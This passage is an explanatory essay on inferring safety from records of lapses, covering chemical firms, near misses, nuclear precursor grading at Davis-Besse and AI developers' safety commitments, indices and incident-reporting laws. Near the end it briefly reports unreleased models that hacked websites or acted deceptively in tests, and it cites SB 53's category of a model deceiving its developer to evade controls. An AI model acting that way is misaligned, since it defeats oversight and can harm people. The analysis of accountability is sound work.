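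Not every firm improves. The study of Dutch chemical companies divided them into seven groups by how their violations changed over 15 years, taking the number of inspections into account. The yearly average fell in some groups, in one from 9.5 violations to 3, and rose in others, in one from 1 to 5.5. These are changes in how often firms broke the rules, and the later violations may have been no more serious than the earlier ones.

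### Disposition, surroundings or scrutiny

Firms may reoffend because their managers keep making the same kind of choice. Kluin and colleagues suggest looking at how many types of rules a firm breaks. A firm that keeps breaking one type may just lack the expertise to follow it, whereas a firm that breaks many types probably has a problem with its culture or structure.

Clinard and Yeager's 38 worst manufacturers had violations in an average of three of six areas, such as labour, pollution and finance. This fits the idea that some companies have a general disposition to break rules. But large companies have more opportunities to break every kind of rule, and companies chosen for having many violations will tend to have several types.

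Links between financial and safety offences are more informative, because the two have no physical connection. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* cites evidence that firms with more workplace safety violations also do more earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019) reports that financial misconduct appears to come before environmental violations. The author suggests this is because firms that manipulate their accounts and still fall short may look for illegal ways to cut costs.

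The same research suggests another explanation, since firms seem to commit more wage theft and more worker safety violations when they are at risk of missing an earnings target. A shortage of money could lead to both false accounts and unsafe workplaces, even under managers who would obey the law in better times. Clinard and Yeager also found some evidence linking financial strain to violations, though their results were mixed. A firm's industry, size and age may matter too. *Pinpointing persistent polluters* found that utilities, large companies and new companies in England were more likely to reoffend.

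If financial pressure causes corporate offences, a firm's record should predict its conduct only while that pressure lasts. A clean record from prosperous years would then be weak evidence of how the firm will behave in a difficult one. This is a reason for caution about any AI developer that has not yet had to give up much to keep its safety commitments.

Disposition is easier to separate from surroundings in people than in firms. Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and year, which largely ruled out the firm's business model and local conditions as explanations. Two companies rarely share their surroundings so closely. The distinction may not matter much to an insurer setting next year's premium, because a bad disposition and lasting financial pressure both raise the risk.

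Closer scrutiny after a first offence can add to a firm's record without any increase in risk. Kluin and colleagues point out that inspectors who find a serious violation usually return to check on it and may discover others. Later inspections can also make reoffending look rarer than it is, because an inspector who returns to examine something else may never see the old fault. Mendeloff and colleagues found that official figures for repeat violations were quite low, but when they compared similar inspections, they found that plants broke the same standard again considerably more often.

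Extra attention from regulators is unlikely to explain most of the repeat offending among financial advisers. About half of the misconduct disclosures came from disputes that customers won or settled, and only about one in six from a regulator's action. But customers can look up an adviser's record, and those who find an earlier offence may be quicker to complain.

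## Whether an accident-free record shows safety or luck

Most mines and restaurants with violations had no death or outbreak soon afterwards. Including them in the comparison corrects the error of studying only disasters, but it can also tempt people to mistake a firm's accident-free record for proof that its lapses were harmless.

### Ten clean years

Suppose that postponing maintenance carries a 1% chance of disaster every year. If one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of ten years without a disaster is

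0.99^10 = 0.904

Out of 100 firms that postpone maintenance, about 90 will go a decade with lower bills and no disaster. Their managers can truthfully tell an inspector that they have always worked this way and nothing has gone wrong. It would take 69 years for half of the firms to have a disaster.

Ten years without an accident at one firm is weak evidence that the firm is safe. Suppose an insurer thinks a firm is equally likely to be careless, with a 1% yearly risk of an accident, or careful, with a 0.1% risk. A careless firm has a 90.4% chance of ten clean years, and a careful one has a 99.0% chance. Ten clean years should therefore raise the insurer's probability that the firm is careful only from 50% to 52%. To favour "careful" by ten to one, the insurer would need about 254 clean years.

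Many firms together can supply that much experience. If 100 firms postponed maintenance for ten years and none had a disaster, a yearly risk of 1% per firm would be hard to believe, because the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 23,000. As a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is 3 divided by the number of firm-years observed, here 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. But pooling works only if the firms are similar and conditions stay the same. NASA could learn little about launching Challenger in the cold from shuttle flights in warm weather, and the record of no AI catastrophe so far covers only a few developers, whose systems keep changing.

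### What the survivors have in common

Firms that learn by watching other firms can watch only the ones still in business, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that risky practices can look good in such a sample even if they have no effect on average performance.

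Suppose 100 cautious firms each make a 5% profit. Another 100 firms gamble, and half of them make 20% while the other half lose 10%, so they also average 5%. If the firms that lost money go bankrupt, a survey of the 150 remaining firms will find that gamblers make 20% and cautious firms 5%. Gambling will appear to quadruple profits because the survey leaves out the gamblers that failed.

Studying only disasters is the same mistake, except that the other column of the table is missing. In the strict industry described earlier, 300 firms had lapses and nine of those had disasters. A historian who studies only disasters sees those nine, so the risk for firms with lapses appears to be 9 in 9. A consultant who visits only firms that avoided disaster sees the other 291, so the risk appears to be 0 in 291. Calculating the true figure, 9 in 300, requires both samples.

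The consultant may also conclude that lapses are profitable. Suppose that skipping inspections saves each of the 300 firms $1 million over the five years, and that a disaster costs $100 million. Each of the 291 firms that had no disaster is then $1 million richer than its careful competitors. But together the 300 firms save $300 million and lose $900 million in nine disasters. If skipping inspections is what raised their risk, they would otherwise have expected less than half a disaster, costing about $43 million, so they took on about $857 million in extra losses to save $300 million.

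Studying both failed and successful firms doesn't guarantee a fair judgement. In a 2004 article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Denrell points out that people call much the same behaviour visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even when they know as much about the failed firm as about the successful one. Denrell also concedes that correcting the sample won't reveal what makes firms succeed, because success depends on many variables and a good deal of chance.

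### Judging a lucky escape

An accident-free record can include near misses, which *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspected that people count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards.

In one experiment, students and people working for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so the participants were largely rating the manager's luck.

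Later experiments asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone in the second experiment saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information made riskier choices, which Dillon and Tinsley attributed to their feeling less at risk.

A near miss can reasonably give some reassurance, because it counts as one more event without a failure, but the reassurance should usually be slight. If 10 of 100 earlier missions failed and the next three did not, the estimated failure rate falls from 10% to 9.7%. A near miss can also be a reason to raise the estimate if it exposes a fault that nobody knew about.

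How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how they judge later risks. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

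Experiments with written scenarios can't show that companies make the same error when lives and money are at stake. Airlines offer a better test because they record near misses in large numbers. According to Georgetown University, the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation".

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US commercial airlines. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines became safer after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines, but they improved after near misses only where there were obvious signs of major risk. Newswise reports that airlines tend to neglect the kinds of near miss that have yet to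 cause an accident, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should be stopped.

Regression to the mean could explain part of an airline's improvement after its own accident, but it can't easily explain improvement after another airline's accident, so airlines probably did learn something. It is less clear whether they were wrong to neglect the milder near misses. Some of those events may be harmless, and their never having caused an accident is weak evidence either way. Madsen credited airlines with paying more attention to near misses than any other industry. The researchers advised them to collect more kinds of near miss and to look for the causes of deviations from normal, including events the industry had once considered unacceptable.

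### Grading events at nuclear plants

A longer list of near misses is hard to use unless someone can tell which ones were dangerous. The mine studies mostly counted incidents without injury equally, however close each came to killing someone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, instead grades events by how likely they were to lead to core damage.

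*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the programme to 1978, when a review committee urged the NRC to use the risk models its researchers had built for hypothetical accidents to analyse real events. The agency set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The work starts with reports that plants must file by law when a safety function fails or they depart from their licence. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute" because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe. This removes much of the detection bias that affects voluntary reports, at least for problems the plant has found.

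After the initial screening, analysts grade each event according to its type. If something upset the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given the equipment that was broken at the time. If equipment was broken but nothing upset the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), did this by multiplying the number of upsets expected during the fault by the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail.

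Suppose a pump is out of service for three months, the plant needs it once in 50 years on average, and its backup fails one time in 100. The increase in the probability of core damage is then

0.25 × (1 ÷ 50) × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the grades, and the right-hand column below gives the number of events that reached each one from 2015 to 2024.

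| Probability of core damage | NRC's term | Events, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | 74 |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | 2 |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | 0 |

The threshold is higher for some events that upset the reactor, which keeps relatively routine shutdowns off the list. On 21 March 2024 a transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the reactor shut down automatically. Hunter puts the probability of core damage at about 6 in a million. The NRC did not log the event as a precursor because that was below 18 in a million, the probability of core damage at Waterford after a complete loss of the normal systems for feeding water and removing heat.

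The NRC logged ten precursors in 2024, one of which came from an inspection finding with no plant report behind it. The ten-year total of 74 is the lowest for any decade of the programme. The count is a poor guide to risk, though, because two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total estimated risk.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The last event to reach the top grade came to light in February 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity in the lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the structural steel, leaving only the stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The owner concluded that the leak had probably lasted six to eight years.

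That autumn the owner reported two further problems. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the screen over the sump, from which the emergency pumps draw water spilled on the floor of the reactor building. The high-pressure pumps could also have failed if that water carried debris. Neither fault mattered much while the lid was sound, because the plant needs the sump only after losing a lot of coolant.

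The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) considers all three faults together over one year. The table shows its main estimates for coolant losses of different sizes.

| Size of break | Normal yearly chance | Chance with the damaged lid | Chance the sump clogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The damaged lid made a large break 6,000 times as likely as usual. A large break would also stir up the most debris. The analysts put the chance that the pumps could not keep running on restricted flow at 0.8, which gives

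0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

The NRC put the total increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, and this one path accounts for most of it. If the lid had been sound, the sump and pump faults would each have added only a few in a million, by the best estimates. Counting the lapses would have given a total of three but would not have shown the danger, which arose because each fault removed a protection against another.

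The figure of 6 in 1,000 is very uncertain. Analysts didn't know how large the cavity had been a year earlier or how fast it had grown, so they relied on experts' judgements. The result also depended on the chance of a clogged sump, and different assumptions moved the total from about 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. All of these figures are above the threshold for a significant precursor.

Even at the NRC's estimate, about 994 out of 1,000 plants in the same condition would get through the year without core damage. A table of lapses and disasters would list Davis-Besse as a plant with lapses and no disaster, leaving out the estimated risk of core damage that the grade records.

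There had been warning signs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that workers had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when the coolers had needed no cleaning. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, said its staff had recognised each problem but not what the problems meant together. The company's investigation, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002), blamed inadequate inspection of the lid. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the owner, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

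These findings have the usual weakness of disaster histories, since they don't show how often coolers got dirty at plants with sound lids.

Davis-Besse appears seven times in the NRC's list of significant precursors, which goes back to the late 1960s. If the NRC's grades are right and the events were independent, the plant still had about a 95% chance of avoiding core damage in all seven. Three Mile Island's second reactor had appeared only once before its accident in 1979. One accident isn't enough to discredit the grades, but it shows that a plant's record can be only weakly related to whether it has an accident, even when analysts have graded every event.

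Some nuclear plants have avoided core damage partly by luck. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage at 0.4 for a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and 0.3 for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. By those estimates, the chance that both plants would avoid it was 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

### What the model has to get right

The accuracy of a grade depends on the model used to calculate it. Sattison argues that an industry's risk assessment must be mature enough for people to trust that it has identified the possible accidents. The NRC's early models covered only four kinds of upset and treated broad classes of reactor as alike. By the mid-1990s the programme had 75 plant-specific models for more than 100 reactors. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, describe a model of the Swiss plant Leibstadt that includes more than 200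 initial upsets and over 21,000 basic failures and human errors, with more than 10,000 pages of documentation.

Analysts can test the parts of such a model, because pumps fail and power lines go down often enough to count, but meltdowns are too rare to test the whole. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their rates were within a factor of ten of those in an earlier risk study. This agreement is useful but limited reassurance, because multiplying three probabilities that are each ten times too low gives a result a thousand times too low.

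A model can also leave out the path that a real accident takes. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the US between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add a missing path once an event reveals it, so the programme also improves the models. But future events may follow other paths that no model contains.

A backup generator that is out of service 1% of the time has a 1% chance of being unavailable at a random moment. If storms both cut the power and flood the generator, that chance is higher when the plant needs it. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that risk estimates often assume the two chances are equal, which is true only in special circumstances, and so make core damage look less likely than it is.

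A grade assigned after an accident can't be counted as a forecast of it. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The NRC lists the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, but the grading programme didn't exist until after the Three Mile Island accident, when analysts already knew what a stuck valve could do.

### Adding the probabilities together

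Analysts disagree about whether the grades of many events can be added up to estimate how often core damage happens. The method is simple:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of the events' probabilities ÷ reactor-years

The method is attractive because hundreds of near misses might be enough to estimate a rate when a handful of accidents is too few. Minarick and Kukielka applied it to 169 precursors they had found among about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

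Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced the report, asked in its preface whether anyone could say if such an accident should be expected every four years or every 100. Wheatley and colleagues object to giving the accident a probability of 1. If a precursor that ended safely could have ended in core damage, the accident at Three Mile Island could also have ended safely, for example if the relief valve had closed. Treating the accident as certain therefore overstates the risk.

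Simply adding up the accident probabilities of separate lapses can overcount the risk, even when no accident happens. Suppose a reactor core is damaged only if outside power fails while the backup generator is out of service. In 1,000 reactor-years, power fails 100 times, and the generator is out for 120 separate months, or 1% of the time, so we should expect one accident. Analysts would give each power failure a probability of 0.01, which adds up to 1. They would also give each month without a generator a probability of 1 in 120, the chance that power fails in that month, which adds up to another 1. The total is 2 because the method counts the same risk once through the power failures and again through the generator outages. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with alternative estimators for the years 1990 to 1993.

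Other errors lower the total, and they don't necessarily cancel those that raise it. Reviewers may screen out events that mattered, and a model that omits a path to core damage will underrate some events. In a foreword to the 1982 report, an NRC official acknowledged that the full meaning and limitations of its core damage calculations were "not clear".

Researchers also disagree about trends in risk. The estimated frequency for 1980 and 1981 was less than a tenth of that for 1969 to 1979, and Wheatley and colleagues find a hundredfold drop in the US after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to new equipment and lessons from the accident. Sattison, however, warns against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the models and the rules for selecting events changed so much. The plants did improve safety, so some of the drop is probably genuine, but the estimates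 can't show how much. Ranking events within a single year avoids this problem, since analysts grade them all roughly the same way.

The alternative is to count real accidents, but there are very few. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide for the NRC on why regulators still need risk models when they have data from accidents such as Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. That gives a rate of about 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but this rate is a poor guide to the risk at any particular plant today. Even a record with no accidents could not have confirmed that the rate was as low as regulators often require of new plants, which is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, there would be an 86% chance of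 no accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, but by the rule of thumb above, such a record would only have shown that the rate was probably below 1 in 5,000.

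## What is recorded about AI developers' lapses

US nuclear plants must report safety failures by law, but until recently AI developers mostly decided for themselves how much to publish about their safety practices. Several groups have scored developers, generally choosing companies by a fixed rule, such as including everyone who signed a certain pledge, so they did not select companies by outcome. But the scores are based mostly on what companies have promised or published, and much less on what they did.

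### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

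They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. A company got a point if they found enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. Slightly more than half of the final scores were points, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, and many of the judgements must have been difficult.

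OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was 53%. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so the study measures disclosure more than conduct.

Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they had no models that produce either, so they could not have broken the promise. On model-weight security, 11 companies scored zero. Some may be careless, but others may be keeping their defences secret, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. Their paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, because it gives Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.

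Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. These two comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much by itself.

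Part of the members' lead comes from the scoring, since companies earned one indicator largely by belonging to the Forum. Without that indicator, the gap would narrow only from 34 points to 32. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. These companies may also simply be better at documenting what they do, and the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help them comply.

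### Promises too vague to break

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed further voluntary pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks from its models. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to name the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories, and officials last updated it on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit opened.

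In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit, assessed the 12 companies that had published such frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores.

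These scores measure promises. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that its framework never mentions.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause doesn't break its word by continuing. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so nobody can check whether a model's risk was acceptable the way an inspector can check a mine's methane level against a legal limit. Companies with the weakest frameworks may therefore have the fewest provable lapses.

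METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four companies had joined the original 16 signatories by December 2025, and that 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

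METR's tracker is the closest to a fair record of conduct, because it covers every signatory and shows whether each one kept a specific promise. But that is the only promise it covers, and a thin framework counts the same as a detailed one.

### Grades for nine developers

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose the companies mainly for how capable their models are, but made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The table gives each company's overall grade and its position on the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

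| Developer | Grade | Seoul commitments | Published framework | Answered survey | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D+ | Signed | Yes | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai | D− | Signed | No | Yes | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Not signed | No | No | No public stance |
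| xAI | F | Signed | Yes | No | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F | Not signed | No | No | No public stance |
| Mistral | F | Signed | No | No | Signed |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may give reviewers more to reward. Answering is also one of the index's 37 indicators. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The overall grade can't show how much of that fall came from worse safety and how much from not answering.

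The index covers companies' promises, their disclosure and some of their conduct. The section on current harms comes closest to measuring conduct, because it includes tests of the companies' models and their record of serious incidents. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C− in that section, ahead of Meta's D−. The order reverses in the section on safety frameworks, which is based on the companies' documents, where Meta got a C− and the two Chinese companies each got a D−.

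Even some of the evidence about conduct comes from the companies themselves. The index lists Anthropic's framework as mostly in operation, but its source is Anthropic's own survey answer. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

Publishing norms also differ between countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already had rules for advanced AI, so its companies relied less on self-governance. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer.

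### Four accusations

Accusations against particular developers are easier to judge after checking whether their rivals did the same thing.

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. It did not answer the survey and received the lowest score of the nine companies in the index. Z.ai had not published a framework either. METR lists four other signatories that hadn't, but they aren't in the index, so they received no failing grade for it. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU code, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

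Salesforce promised the White House that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, would cover its AI systems. In a published account of its progress, Salesforce said it used the programme to prevent AI-powered attacks. Wang and colleagues gave it zero on outside reporting of flaws because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI also scored zero. Wang and colleagues could correct Salesforce because it had made a claim, but they list none of these seven as having published an account of their progress.

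Wang and colleagues also disputed Meta's claim to have kept its promise to share information about risks with governments and other companies. Meta pointed to material it had released about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers gave points for this promise only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Meta still earned three of the four points available. It missed the point for sharing with governments, which only OpenAI and Anthropic earned, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Because 14 of the 16 companies missed that point, missing it does little to distinguish Meta from the others.

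The fourth accusation is that companies changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. Anthropic and OpenAI say they support having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one too. But according to the institute, they would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms that everyone could verify.

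It is debatable whether this counts as a lapse. A company that rewrites a promise before it comes due has not broken it. But as Freshfields summarises it, the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the company's risk threshold has no exception for what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and reasons. A developer can keep its record cleaner by editing its own rules, much as mine owners could by appealing against citations.

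The retreat also doesn't distinguish the four companies from one another. xAI is not on the list, but the institute found that it had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so it had little to retreat from.

### Openness and the size of a record

A developer cannot breach a framework it does not have. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but of the three, only Mistral had promised one, so only Mistral appears in a list of broken promises.

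Developers that publish more give critics more to find. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after the press revealed clauses restricting criticism of the company. Outsiders could not tell whether other developers' policies were better or worse because they could not read them in full. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Anyone compiling OpenAI's lapses can now include that answer, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey.

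The same applies to what developers learn about their own models. The institute found that xAI's evaluations had no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, and a company that doesn't test for an ability won't have to report that a model has it.

This can distort a comparison considerably. In a hypothetical example, Developer A makes many specific promises and publishes a lot, while Developer B does neither.

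| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises specific enough to check | 40 | 10 |
| Promises broken | 4 | 4 |
| Share of breaches that outsiders find | 75% | 25% |
| Breaches on record | 3 | 1 |

Developer B breaks 40% of its promises and Developer A 10%, but A has three times as many breaches on record. Dividing each developer's recorded breaches by its number of promises gives rates of 7.5% for A and 10% for B. These rates rank the developers correctly but hide most of the difference between them, because they account for how many promises each developer made but not for how often its breaches are detected.

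The scoring studies tend to favor open developers, because they give no credit for precautions that a company keeps to itself. An open developer therefore tends to look good in an index and bad in a list of known lapses. Anthropic had the highest grade from the Future of Life Institute, the highest score from SaferAI and the second-highest in the White House study. It is also one of the two companies whose safety incidents have drawn the most official attention. These facts don't show whether Anthropic is more careful than a developer that publishes little.

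Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that documented AI incidents were increasing, while developers' transparency about their most general models fell in 2025 after improving the year before. The increase in incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that more people are recording what goes wrong. Developers' own reports can't settle which explanation is right, because Stanford HAI also found that independent tests do not always confirm them.

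### Subpoenas for two companies

In the summer of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. Days earlier, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) had reported that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents.

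An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

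A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that a company did anything wrong. But it can produce the internal memos and unanswered warnings that disaster histories rely on. Suppose five developers each had 1,000 incidents last year, and outsiders normally learn about 1% of them. Each would have ten on record. If investigators then uncovered half of the incidents at two of the companies, those two would have about 500 each on record while the others still had ten, even though all five had behaved equally well.

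The FTC had reasons to look at OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi describes several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively in tests. The two companies may have had more incidents than other developers, in which case they deserve the attention. The reported total can't establish that without a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks the models carried out. Thirty thousand incidents would be one in every 100 tasks if the models had carried out three million, and one in every 100,000 if they had carried out three billion. A comparison would also need figures from developers that were not searching their logs at the time.

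### What developers now have to report

Stelling and colleagues explain that a new California law, SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish a safety framework. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Companies it covers should no longer be able to avoid lapses by having no framework, as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud could under the voluntary system.

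Each company still writes its own framework, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that makes detailed commitments can be fined for more things than one that promises to act "as appropriate". The law could therefore encourage vague promises, which are already the main obstacle to establishing a breach.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists four kinds of incident:

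- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm to have happened already. A missing report, a skipped test, or a theft of model weights that hurt nobody would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. These reports may eventually provide a good record of disasters and a few near misses, but they will contain very few lapses. The data on US mines have a similar gap.

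The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and file a final report within 60 days after that. They must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and give users a clear way to report them. This should make detection more even among signatories, but Meta declined to sign, and three of the nine developers in the index have taken no public position. The reports go to the authorities, so outsiders can compare companies only if officials publish the results for each company.

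The US government has started to impose its own requirements. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix their causes, according to Curi. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the task force also ordered work on a system for receiving such reports. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the auditors apply the same checks everywhere and publish what they find, researchers will be able to compare developers that have attracted complaints with those that have not.

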